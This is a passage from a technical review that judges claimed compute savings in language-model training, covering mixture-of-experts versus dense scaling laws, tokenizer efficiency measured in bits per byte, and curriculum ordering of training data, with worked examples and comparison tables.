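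This result still comes from a single pair of models, trained by a company that was developing a family of mixture-of-experts models. The dense model's learning rate also came from a scaling rule instead of a search at full size. The earlier optimizer comparisons showed that a badly set learning rate can halve training efficiency. An error that large would reduce 7x to about 3.5x, so poor tuning alone is unlikely to bring the result down to 2x.

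The measured gain also depends on when the models are compared. The dense model learned faster at first, and Ling-mini-beta caught up only later, so a comparison early in training or after a much shorter run would have shown a smaller gain or none.

### Where the 20x figure comes from

Krajewski and colleagues trained more than 100 mixture-of-experts models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, on 16 to 130 billion tokens, and some dense models for comparison. In most of these experiments, the experts in each layer together held 64 times as many parameters as an ordinary feed-forward layer. Their law for the loss, with N as the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and G the granularity, is:

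L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147

For dense models they fitted:

L = 0.47 + 16.3 / N^0.126 + 26.7 / D^0.127

Their optimal mixture-of-experts model for 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP has about a billion active parameters, trains on 29 billion tokens and reaches a predicted loss of 2.491. By the dense formula, a dense model needs at least 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP to reach the same loss, with 3.7 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens. That is 19 times as much compute.

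The mixture-of-experts side of this comparison is already an extrapolation. The team's largest sparse model had about 85 million active parameters, so even on 130 billion tokens it would have used less than 10^20 FLOP. A systematic handicap on one side could distort the comparison far more than random error. When the team left out the best fifth of its models and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 0.019, equivalent to a difference of about 16 percent in compute on the dense curve.

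Tian and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between 20x and their own results: a different definition of granularity, the use of the same hyperparameters for every run, and sparser models. Sparsity accounts for little of the gap, since setting their formula to 1 active expert in 64 with matching granularity raises the gain at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.5x to 5.5x. Reaching 20x would take another factor of almost four. Uniform hyperparameters that suited the sparse models might account for much of that factor, but no experiment has isolated their effect.

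The claim of a gain of more than 40x above 10^25 FLOP is weaker still. At that scale, the law predicts losses between 1.37 and 1.50. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates of the lowest loss possible on text, and these start at 1.68, above the predicted losses. Those estimates come from other datasets, but the law's own floor of 0.47 is clearly not the loss at which the curves flatten, and any gain calculated so far from the data depends on that loss.

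### Equal training FLOP and equal size

A third scaling study, *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025), varied total parameters and sparsity together at fixed training budgets. It found neither a fixed 2x gain nor a 20x gain. When total parameters could grow freely, sparser models always reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total size rose and the best number of active parameters fell, which left compute for more tokens. The study's scaling law also predicted the losses of models with 98 percent of experts inactive, although the fit excluded those models.

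The main text reports these results as loss values. A commentator who read values off the appendix charts estimated gains of about 3x for eightfold sparsity and 6x for thirtyfold. These rough readings are close to the 2.9x and 5.1x that the formula from Tian and colleagues gives for coarse experts at 10^22 FLOP. Results from two teams using different methods thus suggest a gain well above 2x for very sparse models.

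When the total number of parameters is fixed instead, making the model sparser means using fewer parameters per token, and at some point the loss gets worse. Abnar and colleagues found a best level of sparsity for each combination of total size and compute. A model that is small for its compute budget does better with more of its parameters active, while one that is large for its budget does better when it is very sparse, because using less compute per token lets it train on enough text. The paper contradicts itself on how the best sparsity at a fixed size changes as the budget grows. It falls according to the main text, which fits this explanation, but rises according to the summary.

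Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model can be too sparse, which seems to contradict all of this, but they held total size and text fixed and did not account for the extra compute that denser models use. They put the lowest loss at 43 percent of parameters active for models with 20 billion total parameters, falling to 20 percent for models with a trillion. They also kept the number of active experts fixed, so raising the active share meant using fewer, bigger experts, which is why the loss eventually rose again at high shares. When they took compute into account, the best range fell to between 5 and 9 percent. Their runs covered models up to 9 billion total parameters and 100 billion tokens, so the figures for a trillion parameters are also extrapolations.

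These results are compatible, but they apply to different situations. A developer with a fixed compute budget and plenty of memory needs comparisons at equal training FLOP, while someone who must fit a model onto given hardware needs the comparison at equal total size, where the best design is less sparse and the saving is smaller. According to Tian and colleagues, a 2025 study by Ludziejewski and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models can beat dense ones even under limits on memory or total parameters.

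### Does the gain grow with the budget?

In 2022, Clark and colleagues reached a conclusion that is hard to square with these gains. They found that the advantage over dense models shrinks as models grow. In the formula that Krajewski and colleagues quote from them, having E experts changes the loss of a model with N parameters by this factor:

E^(−(b + c × log N))

With the fitted values, the exponent moves towards zero as N increases and eventually changes sign. The fit therefore predicted that dense models would do better beyond about a trillion parameters.

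Clark and colleagues trained all their models on 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues, and later Tian and colleagues, attribute the result to that choice. A large model with too little text is undertrained whatever its design, and mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones. Under the allocation rules from Tian and colleagues, a model that activates 7.8 percent of its experts should be trained on 1.6 times as many tokens as a dense model with the same budget of 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Extended to 10^22 FLOP, the rules give a ratio of 1.8, or about 320 billion tokens against 180 billion.

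This explanation is convincing for developers with text to spare. Those who have used up their best text are closer to the situation Clark and colleagues tested, and their gain may well shrink as models grow. Few, however, would train a trillion parameters on only 130 billion tokens.

When the amount of training text grows with the compute budget, the evidence suggests that the gain grows too. In the formula from Tian and colleagues, it grows by about 26 percent with each tenfold increase in compute when 3.1 percent of experts are active. Krajewski and colleagues estimate that it doubles between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, which is about 15 percent per tenfold increase.

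Abnar and colleagues report no significant change in the effect of sparsity on loss across their compute budgets. However, the same reduction in loss equals a larger compute gain where the loss curve is flatter. By the Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 is equivalent to a compute gain of 2.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 5.2x at 10^22. Their result therefore fits a compute gain that rises with scale, at least within the range they tested.

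*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (Zoubeirou a Mayaki, 2026) gives some theoretical reason for caution. It derives upper bounds on the error of mixture-of-experts models under simplifying assumptions, including that the function to be learned is smooth and the data have a low-dimensional structure. When model size is counted in active parameters, the bounds have the same exponents as for dense models, and routing mainly changes the constants. If real models behaved like the bounds, the gain over dense models would stay roughly constant with scale. But the bounds are worst-case guarantees, and Zoubeirou a Mayaki notes that experts which specialise well can do better.

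The newest empirical work, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), supports the claim about loss but raises doubt about whether FLOP is the right budget. It fitted a law like the one from Abnar and colleagues to new runs, separately for each degree of expert splitting, and tested it on larger models than those used to fit it. Greater sparsity again lowered the achievable loss at every FLOP budget, with more total and fewer active parameters. The title implies that the best model for a FLOP budget may not be the best one for a real cluster of machines.

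### Memory, communication and serving

None of the large gains above takes memory into account. Ling-mini-beta needs a seventh of the arithmetic of the dense model it matched, but almost three times the memory. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 35 gigabytes, against 12 for the dense model. Training needs several times more memory for gradients and optimizer data.

A model too large for one chip has its experts spread over several. At each mixture-of-experts layer, tokens must travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results must travel back. This traffic adds almost nothing to the FLOP count but takes time. Abnar and colleagues left it out because it depends heavily on the hardware, and they warn that it could grow with sparsity. Krajewski and colleagues warn that it could also grow as experts get finer.

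The gain in hours is the gain in FLOP multiplied by the mixture-of-experts run's speed relative to the dense run, in operations per second. If the mixture-of-experts run is half as fast, a 7x gain in FLOP becomes 3.5x in time, and a 2x gain disappears. Tian and colleagues give no timings for their pair, so readers can't work out how many hours the sparse model saved. Sanderson and colleagues' 11x gain is measured in time, but it doesn't come from a matched pair.

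Serving the finished model raises a similar problem. Arithmetic per token depends on the active parameters, which favours the sparse model, but the machine has to keep all the experts in memory. A busy machine also processes many tokens at once, and different tokens use different experts. If each token uses 12 of 384 experts and the router spreads them evenly, 100 tokens together use about 96 percent of the experts in a layer, so the machine has to read nearly the whole model from memory. According to Abnar and colleagues, Yun and colleagues concluded in 2024 that adding experts can make a model considerably more expensive to run even when it hardly affects the cost of training.

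### Equal loss with unequal abilities

Two models with the same loss may be good at different things. Abnar and colleagues found that loss predicted benchmark results equally well at all levels of sparsity for language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but in reading comprehension, denser models did better than sparser ones with the same loss. They suspect that such tasks benefit from more computation per token. They also found that letting models write out their reasoning helped mixture-of-experts models more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters.

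Ling-mini-beta's scores fit this only in part. It averaged 45.5 over all benchmarks, against 44.0 for the dense model, and led in reading comprehension by 71.6 to 69.2. It also led by 16 points on HumanEval-Plus, a coding test, but on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0. Differences this large in both directions suggest that the models have different strengths that the average doesn't show, though some of the differences may be noise from single runs.

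According to Abnar and colleagues, Jelassi and colleagues (2024) found that adding experts kept improving memorisation, while reasoning levelled off and fell behind that of dense models with the same total number of parameters. A 7x gain measured by loss could therefore be smaller for someone who mainly needs reasoning, and larger for someone who needs a model that knows many facts.

### A checklist for new claims

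1. Find the dense model that reached the same loss. If the announcement only compares the cost with that of a dense model of equal total size, it has not measured a gain.
2. Work out the share of experts active on each token and the size of each expert, using one definition throughout. With an eighth of fairly coarse experts active, 3x at 10^22 FLOP is in line with the best available formula, while 10x would call for strong evidence.
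3. Look up the compute of the largest run on each side. A claim of 20x needs a dense run 20 times as expensive as the sparse one, and if nobody trained it, the figure comes from a fitted curve.
4. Check that the researchers tuned learning rate and batch size for both designs and let both finish their schedules. Dense settings can hurt a sparse model, and an early comparison favours the dense one.
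5. Ask how much text each model saw. A saving that relies on nearly twice as much text is of little use to a developer who has run out of it.
6. For a claim about time or money, look for measured training speed and memory use on the hardware in question.
7. Read the individual benchmark scores as well as the average, especially for reasoning.

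## How to judge a tokenizer claim

Replacing a current tokenizer saves little compute when training a model on English text. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained more than 1,300 models to compare ways of splitting text. To match the standard method's quality at their largest budget, the best version of each modern alternative needed between 5 percent less and 50 percent more compute. Claims of larger savings usually rest on a character-level baseline, a language that the old tokenizer handled badly, or compute saved when running the model after training.

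### Byte-pair encoding on a short string

The standard method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly joining the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often. As Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) explain in *SuperBPE*, it normally splits the text at the spaces first, so that no token can extend over two words. Take the text "hot pot hot pots hot" and leave the spaces aside:

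1. At the start every letter is a token, which makes 16 tokens.
2. The pair "o" and "t" occurs five times, more than any other. It becomes the token "ot", and 11 tokens remain.
3. The pair "h" and "ot" occurs three times and becomes "hot", which leaves 8 tokens.
4. The pair "p" and "ot" occurs twice and becomes "pot". The text now has 6 tokens: hot, pot, hot, pot, s, hot.

Real tokenizers keep merging until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, such as 128,000 entries for Meta's Llama 3. They learn the merges from a sample of text before the model's training begins, and the vocabulary then stays the same.

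The example has 20 characters, including spaces, and each is one byte, so the final tokens average 3.3 bytes. This average, called the compression rate, determines how many tokens a given text contains. Since training compute is 6ND, training a model of fixed size on the same text takes a fifth less compute if the average token grows from 4 bytes to 5.

Longer tokens usually require a larger vocabulary, which adds compute because the model's output layer calculates a score for every entry at each step. In the BPE models that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained, the layers that handle the vocabulary took 73 percent of the compute in the smallest model and 7 percent in the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. A large vocabulary therefore looks worse in a small experiment than it would in a large model.

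Enlarging the vocabulary also brings diminishing returns. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's embedding table (the list of vectors for its tokens) is four times as large as Llama 2's, but the average token grew only from 3.7 to 4.4 bytes. That cuts the number of tokens by 16 percent.

### Bits per byte

Longer tokens are harder to predict because each one contains more text. Suppose a model gives "hot" a probability of 0.1 and then "pot" a probability of 0.2. The losses are 2.30 and 1.61, an average of 1.96 per token. If "hot pot" were a single token, an equally good model would give it a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91. The per-token loss is twice as high, even though both models predict the text equally well.

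Dividing by the amount of text removes this effect. For a loss L in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce, and an average of T bytes per token:

bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × T)

A model with a loss of 2.60 at 4 bytes per token scores 0.94 bits per byte. One with a loss of 3.10 at 5 bytes per token scores 0.89, so the model with the higher loss is better. At 5 bytes per token, any loss below 3.25 would beat the first model.

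The bytes per token must come from the same test text as the loss, and both models must be tested on that text. Limisiewicz and colleagues show why by inserting a meaningless extra byte after each real one in their English data. The best score fell from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte, although the text contained no less information. Models trained on Hindi scored 0.337, largely because Hindi takes about 2.6 times as many bytes as English to say the same thing. Bits per byte therefore can't show whether a model is better at Hindi than at English.

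Setting the context length in tokens can also bias a comparison. The context is the stretch of text that a model can use for a prediction, and 2,048 tokens hold more text when the tokens are longer. This favours the tokenizer with longer tokens, because the start of a passage is the hardest part to predict and makes up a smaller share of a longer passage. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this bias by giving every model a context of 8,192 bytes.

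The amount of training text also affects the comparison. The usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter suits only one token length. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that every tokenizer gave the best results at roughly 60 bytes of English per parameter, which is 15 tokens of 4 bytes or 10 tokens of 6 bytes. If two models with these token lengths both got 20 tokens per parameter, the one with 6-byte tokens would be further from its best ratio of text to parameters.

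### Where the 1.68x figure comes from

Gundlach and colleagues took their tokenizer gain of 1.68x from a calculation by Ali and colleagues of the compute needed to process German. Ali and colleagues built 24 tokenizers and trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on each. They calculated the training compute per word by multiplying the compute per token by the average number of tokens per word. The largest gap was on German documents, where training with an English tokenizer with 100,000 entries took 68 percent more compute per word than training with a 50,000-entry tokenizer built from five European languages. The larger vocabulary probably accounts for a few percent of the gap. On English documents, the difference between English and multilingual tokenizers was marginal.

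In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) objects that the figure compares best practice with the obviously bad idea of using an English-only tokenizer on multilingual text. He is right that we can learn little from it about progress in English. But Ali and colleagues note that developers had in fact trained multilingual models this way.

For a fairer measure of progress, Byrnes cites a comparison between GPT-2's 2019 tokenizer and the one in nanochat, a recent low-cost recipe for matching GPT-2. The newer tokenizer compresses text 0 to 15 percent better, depending on the type of text. Byrnes thinks the improvement probably comes from training the tokenizer on better text. For a model of fixed size, it would reduce the compute needed to process the same text by about 15 percent at most.

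The figure for German could also be higher than 68 percent, because the 68 percent leaves out differences in quality. All the models trained on about the same number of tokens, so those with inefficient tokenizers trained on less text. Across the five languages, the model with GPT-2's tokenizer averaged 39.4 percent on benchmarks, and the model with the best multilingual tokenizer averaged 41.4 percent. Closing that gap would take more compute. The English models' averages ranged only from 48.7 to 50.8 percent, and some of that range may be chance, because Ali and colleagues trained each model once.

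Gundlach and colleagues left the tokenizer gain of about 1.6x out of their main totals, but their discussion includes it in a combined small-scale gain of 75.8x over the LSTM. Without it, the combined gain would be about 47x.

### Tokenizers at equal quality

Limisiewicz and colleagues list the lowest bits per byte each method reached at eight budgets, from 10^19 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which makes it possible to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. Interpolating between those values gives the compute each method needs, relative to ordinary BPE, to reach the same score. A figure above 1x means the method needs more compute than BPE.

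| Method | Bytes per token | Compute relative to BPE, at 10^20 FLOP | Compute relative to BPE, at 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single characters | 1.0 | 8.3x | 6.1x |
| Byte Latent Transformer, single bytes | 1 | 4.5x | 2.6x |
| BPE with 90% of the vocabulary disabled | 3.7 | 1.2x | 0.95x |
| Byte Latent Transformer, 4 bytes | 4 | 1.4x | 1.0x |
| SuperBPE | 6.2 | 1.2x | 1.5x |

Moving from characters to BPE thus saves a factor of six to eight, far more than two. But the character models were handicapped by a vocabulary of 148,000 entries, all of which the output layer had to score for every character. BPE's advantage at the largest budget is 2.6x over a byte-level model without this large vocabulary, though that model also has a different architecture.

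Either way, language-model developers already have this gain, because they adopted BPE years ago. A new tokenizer has to beat BPE, and the evidence doesn't show a large saving over it. The 5 percent advantage from disabling most of the vocabulary corresponds to a difference of 0.0013 bits per byte, and Limisiewicz and colleagues call such differences small. They also used one learning rate for every model size and tokenizer, and better tuning could change the ranking of methods this close.

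### Tokens longer than a word

SuperBPE first learns ordinary BPE tokens, then allows merges across spaces. In the example, the most frequent pair at that point is "hot" followed by "pot", and merging it reduces the text from 6 tokens to 4. On English text, with a vocabulary of 200,000, Liu and colleagues measured 4.45 bytes per token for BPE and up to 6.63 for SuperBPE, or up to 33 percent fewer tokens.

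The SuperBPE paper compares 8-billion-parameter models trained with BPE and SuperBPE tokenizers, using the same training compute, enough for about 330 billion tokens. The best SuperBPE model averaged 43.8 percent over 30 tasks, against 39.8 for BPE, and needed 27 percent less compute to process the same text. The SuperBPE version with the longest tokens compressed text more and needed 35 percent less compute than BPE, but its average was 3.1 points higher than BPE's rather than 4.0.

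Almost the whole benchmark gain comes from multiple-choice tests, where SuperBPE led by 9.7 points on average. On the other 18 tasks, its average lead was about 0.3 points, based on the published scores. This may explain why SuperBPE does better on the benchmarks even though it needs more compute than BPE in the table above.

Part of the multiple-choice gain may come from the answer format. The BPE model in Liu's comparison scored 29.7 percent on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a passage and where guessing gives 25 percent. A model that Limisiewicz and colleagues trained with less than half the parameters and about an eighth of the compute scored 70.6 percent on the same test in a different format. The BPE model's score therefore probably understates its ability.

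With the same training FLOP, the SuperBPE model also trained on more than a third more text, because each token covered more of it. A developer with a limited supply of text might not get that advantage. Converting the four-point benchmark gain into a compute saving would require training a stronger BPE model that reaches the same average.

### Models without a fixed vocabulary

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) groups bytes into patches as it processes text. A small model estimates how uncertain the next byte is, and a new patch begins wherever the uncertainty passes a threshold. A light encoder turns each patch into a vector, the large transformer runs once per patch, and a light decoder turns the result back into bytes. For example, after "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict but the letters after it are easy, so the large transformer does not need to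 run for each one. Raising the threshold makes the patches longer without enlarging a vocabulary.

Pagnoni and colleagues trained versions of BLT with up to 8 billion parameters on as much as 4 trillion bytes. They report the same performance as Llama 3's design at equal training FLOP, so their claimed training gain is about 1x. The saving is in inference (running the finished model), where BLT can use up to 50 percent fewer FLOP if the developer accepts slightly worse results.

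In the experiments by Limisiewicz and colleagues, BLT caught up with BPE only at the largest budget. Their version lacked the original's vectors for common byte sequences, and the original might have caught up sooner. H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also groups bytes inside the model, but it trains a component to predict the boundaries. According to Limisiewicz and colleagues, work on both designs shows that they can surpass ordinary tokenizers when training compute is large enough. The trend in their own data is consistent with that, but their runs end at the point where BLT matches BPE.

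A tokenizer that saves inference compute also needs to be compared with a smaller model that uses the same amount, because a developer can reduce inference compute simply by training a smaller model. Using 2 × 10^21 FLOP of training compute, Limisiewicz and colleagues compared a BLT model with 3.3 billion parameters and 4-byte patches with one that had 6.7 billion parameters and 8-byte patches. Both used about 2.1 billion FLOP per byte at inference. The smaller model scored 70.6 percent on HellaSwag and the larger one 68.6 percent, so at that training budget, long patches were not the best way to use a fixed amount of inference compute.

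### Whether larger models need longer tokens

Tao and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the best vocabulary size grows with the model, which implies longer tokens at larger scale. Limisiewicz and colleagues found instead that the best token length shrinks with scale. In BLT, the best average length fell from 3.7 bytes at 10^20 FLOP to 3.3 bytes at 2 × 10^21 FLOP. They suggest that shorter tokens help because the model then does more computation on the same text.

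They attribute the disagreement partly to the overhead of the vocabulary. Tao and colleagues lengthened tokens by enlarging the vocabulary, which takes a larger share of a small model's resources than of a large one's, so the best vocabulary size they found grows with the model. Limisiewicz and colleagues kept that overhead nearly constant. They also tested a wider range of token lengths and fixed the context in bytes, whereas Tao and colleagues fixed it in tokens. The two groups were therefore partly answering different questions. The Over-Tokenized Transformer of 2025 avoids some of the overhead by enlarging only the input vocabulary, which takes memory but adds almost no computation in the output layer.

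The best token length falls as the compute budget grows, but extrapolating this trend far is risky. For a budget of C FLOP, Limisiewicz and colleagues estimate the best number of bytes per token as 18.2 / C^0.035 for BLT and 1577 / C^0.129 for ordinary tokenizers. At 10^25 FLOP, these formulas give 2.4 bytes for BLT and 0.9 bytes for ordinary tokenizers, which is less than one English letter. The team tested no ordinary tokenizer between 1.01 and 3.71 bytes per token.

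At least one developer has nevertheless moved to shorter tokens. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, measured 3.1 characters per token in English for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 and 4.8, compared with about 4.2 to 4.8 for other model families. Earlier Claude models also had longer tokens. Anthropic's reason can't be inferred from this measurement. Because token lengths differ this much between models, prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of processing a text.

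### Other languages and code

Outside English, the choice of tokenizer alone can change the number of tokens needed for the same text by a factor of four to six. *M-GATE* found that the tokenizers of Mistral and NVIDIA need about 13 times as many tokens for Khmer as for similar English text. With Google's tokenizer, no script needs more than 3.4 times as many.

When a tokenizer reduces the number of tokens needed for one language, the saving applies only to the share of training spent on that language. If Khmer makes up 1 percent of the training tokens, a fivefold reduction saves 0.8 percent of all training tokens. But people who use the model in Khmer pay for 80 percent fewer tokens.

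More compression is not always better in these languages either. Limisiewicz and colleagues found a best token length for each of the six languages they tested, from 3.7 bytes in English to 8.1 in Hindi. The widely used Llama 3, Qwen 3 and EuroLLM tokenizers tended to make tokens too long in English and Arabic, and too short in Vietnamese and Hindi.

The evidence on code is thinner. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chirkova and Troshin in which a well-configured tokenizer either shortened code sequences by up to 40 percent or, with less compression, improved results by up to 2 percent. In Liu's comparison, SuperBPE scored 2.5 points lower on one coding test and 0.8 points higher on another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained on plain text and left code for later work, so the token lengths they found best may not apply to code.

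### What limits the gain

If BPE tokens cannot cross spaces, their average length cannot exceed the average word length, which was 4.68 bytes in the text Liu and colleagues used. A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens already averages 4.45 bytes per token, so even an unlimited vocabulary would remove only another 5 percent of the tokens.

Tokens that cross spaces can be longer, but the amount of information in the text also limits their length. A token from a vocabulary of V entries can carry at most log2(V) bits, which is 17.6 bits for 200,000 entries. Doubling the vocabulary raises this limit by one bit. At 0.85 bits per byte, roughly the best score in these experiments, one more bit lets each token cover little more than one extra byte of text, and only if the text uses all the entries equally often.

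Some tokens occur much less often than others, and rare tokens give the model few examples to learn from. Under Zipf's law, a rough description of word frequencies, the thousandth most common token occurs a thousandth as often as the most common one. By that rule, the rarest of 50,257 tokens would occur about 125 times in a run of 72 million tokens, the size of the component tests by Gundlach and colleagues. With a vocabulary of a million tokens, the rarest would occur about five times. In a run of 330 billion tokens, the rarest of 200,000 would still occur more than 100,000 times, so large runs can support larger vocabularies than small runs can.

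Even in a large model, languages with little training text remain closer to the small run. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that these languages are the most sensitive to the choice of tokenizer. Giving them a larger share of the text used to build the tokenizer, which should give them more and longer tokens, made their bits per byte worse. This effect was larger when training repeated the same data.

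## How to judge a curriculum claim

Changing only the order of the training text has saved little compute in most careful tests. Published claims reach 12.5x, but the largest figures either come from comparisons that allow a somewhat worse model or include savings from other changes. There is better evidence for keeping the best text for the end of training, which has raised maths and coding scores in large runs, although the researchers did not measure the compute saved. All of these methods depend on the learning rate, which most developers lower towards the end of training, just when the best text arrives.

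### How developers order text

The classic curriculum presents easy text before hard text, so a program first gives each document a difficulty score. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues tried six scores, including how far the text compresses, how varied its vocabulary is, how readable it is and how badly an existing language model predicts it. Computing each score for 10 billion tokens took less than half an hour on one machine, while training a small model on that text took about 84 hours on an A100 chip.

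Li, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSpeed Data Efficiency*, scored text by how rare its words are:

difficulty = −Σ ln p(w)

Here p(w) is a word's share of the whole training set, and the sum runs over the words in a sample. A word that makes up 1 percent of the text adds 4.6 to the sum, and one that occurs once in a million words adds 13.8. A pacing rule then sets how quickly harder samples enter training. The team started with the easiest 1 percent and widened the pool with the square root of the steps taken, so a quarter of the way through the curriculum the pool held about half the data. The hope is that a model learns common patterns faster if it trains on them before the rare and complicated ones.

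Another kind of curriculum lengthens the sequences of text that the model processes at once during training. Attention compares each token with the earlier ones in its sequence, so shorter sequences need less computation per token. Developers usually join random documents end to end and cut the result into pieces of one fixed length. *Dataset Decomposition* (Pouransari, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead splits each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two, so a document of 1,792 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 512 and 256. Every training step uses the same total number of tokens, in pieces of a single length, and the curriculum favours short pieces at first.

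Developers can also save their best text for a final stage, often called mid-training. Good text is scarce, and a model may forget what it learned early on, so using the same documents late might get more out of them. Feng, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024), in *Maximize Your Data's Potential*, raised the share of maths from 2.9 percent in the first phase to 24 percent in the second, and cut web pages from 59 to 31 percent. A classifier had sorted the web pages into five quality bands. To rate other sources, the team continued training a model on each one for 50 billion tokens and compared benchmark scores. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, ranked documents by their resemblance to instruction-following examples and popular Reddit explanations, then trained from the lowest-ranked to the highest.

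### An early lead and a real saving

Suppose a model trained on randomly ordered data for 10,000 steps scores 45 percent on a benchmark at step 5,000 and 48 percent at the end. With a curriculum, the model reaches 45 percent at step 3,500, which is 30 percent fewer steps, but it still finishes at 48 percent after 10,000 steps.

- At the mid-run score, the gain is 5,000 / 3,500, or 1.4x.
- At the final score, the gain is 10,000 / 10,000, or 1x.

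A developer who wants the 48 percent model saves nothing. One who needs only 45 percent can't count on the 1.4x speed-up either, because the random-order run was probably still in the middle of its learning-rate schedule at step 5,000. Kaddour and colleagues found the same problem in other speed-up claims.

The four main positive studies differ in what they compare:

| Study | Headline claim | Model and training text | Basis of the claim |
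|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 18 to 45% fewer steps | 0.5 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | Time to reach the baseline's best score, or 99.5% of it, during a run |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5x less text from the curriculum alone | 1.3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens against 300 billion | Final scores of complete runs |
| Pouransari and colleagues | More than 6x less time | 0.41 billion parameters, up to 1.1 trillion tokens | Final scores of complete runs |
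| Feng and colleagues | 3.4% higher average score | 8 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | Final scores at equal budgets, with no saving measured |

### Sorting from easy to hard

Zhang and colleagues compared each curriculum with a random shuffle on the average of eight benchmarks. Sorting strictly by vocabulary diversity matched the baseline's best score in 17.9 percent fewer steps, a 1.2x speedup. Drawing on ten groups of increasing difficulty, ranked by compressibility, matched it in 39.5 percent fewer steps, a 1.7x speedup. The advertised saving of up to 45 percent is for reaching 99.5 percent of the baseline's best score. The strictly sorted runs led mainly during the first 4 billion tokens, and by the end most were level with random order or slightly ahead.

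The team kept the learning rate fixed, so a developer could stop one of these runs at any point. But a fixed rate is a weak baseline. In *Straight to Zero*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained a 610-million-parameter model with two schedules. Training on 80 tokens per parameter while lowering the learning rate to zero gave a lower loss than training on 200 while lowering it to a tenth of its peak. That is a 2.5x saving from the schedule alone, more than any of the sorted runs achieved. The benefit grows with the length of training, so it would probably be smaller in the short runs by Zhang's team.

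Several of the benchmarks were also too hard for models this small. A model of the same size and training length, which the team used to compare hardware, scored 19 percent on ARC-Challenge and 18 percent on OpenBookQA, while guessing gives about 25 percent on each. But when the team repeated the baseline and six of the best settings twice more, those settings still had an advantage on average, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

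Some of the advantage came from leaving out the hardest text, and some came from the order. The researchers took the text that three sorted runs had used before their best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), shuffled it and trained new models on it. These models beat the random baseline but did worse than the sorted runs. The quadratic pacing rule also changes both the mix of text and its order, because it takes about a quarter of its text from the hardest tenth of the pool.

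Using the curriculum only as a first phase gave more lasting results. After 10 billion sorted tokens and 10 billion shuffled ones, the best model scored 3.5 percent above one trained in random order throughout. The lead was 2.0 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and about 3.1 percent in a run extended to 100 billion tokens. These leads lasted to the end of training, but all the runs used the same fixed learning rate, and a baseline with proper learning-rate decay might have closed the gap.

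Other results for difficulty sorting are weaker. When Li and colleagues ordered text only by word rarity, their model scored 42.3 percent on 19 tasks, against 42.5 for random order. With ten worked examples in each prompt, the scores were 44.5 for rarity order and 44.0 for random order. *Curriculum learning for language modeling* (Campos, 2021) tested several linguistic measures of difficulty and found no compelling evidence that they helped. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on roughly as much text as a child encounters, 13 teams tried curriculum learning, making it the most popular approach. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), most of these attempts brought no consistent improvement, although one curriculum model did well.

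Sorting may help so little because models learn in largely the same order however the data is sorted. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked simple skills in four model families of 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the skills appeared in much the same order across models and data mixtures. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes the evidence on curricula as mixed and found that runs with differently ordered data passed through the same broad phases. A curriculum would then change what a model reads in each phase without changing the phases. The same paper suggests that a curriculum could still help small models by keeping later training stable.

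### Starting with short sequences

Most of the gain Li and colleagues measured came from sequence length. They cut their samples to 80 tokens at first and gradually lengthened them to 2,048. After 300 billion tokens, this alone raised the score from 42.5 to 43.4, and adding word rarity to the curriculum raised it to 43.6. The length curriculum only shortened training from 260 hours to 257, so its main benefit was a better model.

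To measure the saving in text, the team compared complete runs of different lengths, using both curricula together:

| Tokens | Random order, no examples in prompt | Curriculum, no examples | Random order, ten examples | Curriculum, ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 billion | 42.5 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 44.9 |
| 200 billion | 41.9 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 44.5 |
| 150 billion | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 43.7 |

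The 1.5x claim is based on a curriculum run with 200 billion tokens that beat a random-order run with 300 billion. It is a gain at equal final quality, but the measure is too coarse to establish its size. On the ten-example tests, random order did as well with 200 billion tokens as with 300 billion, so the same method would give random order a 1.5x saving over itself. The curriculum did better in all six comparisons at equal amounts of text, so some real gain is likely.

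The paper's much larger figure of 12.5x applies to a model that keeps only 95 percent of the baseline's quality. It also includes the effect of a second technique, in which each middle layer skips a random subset of the tokens. A model trained on data in random order can reach 95 percent early too, with about twice as much training as the combined method needs, so the two techniques together save about 2x at that quality.

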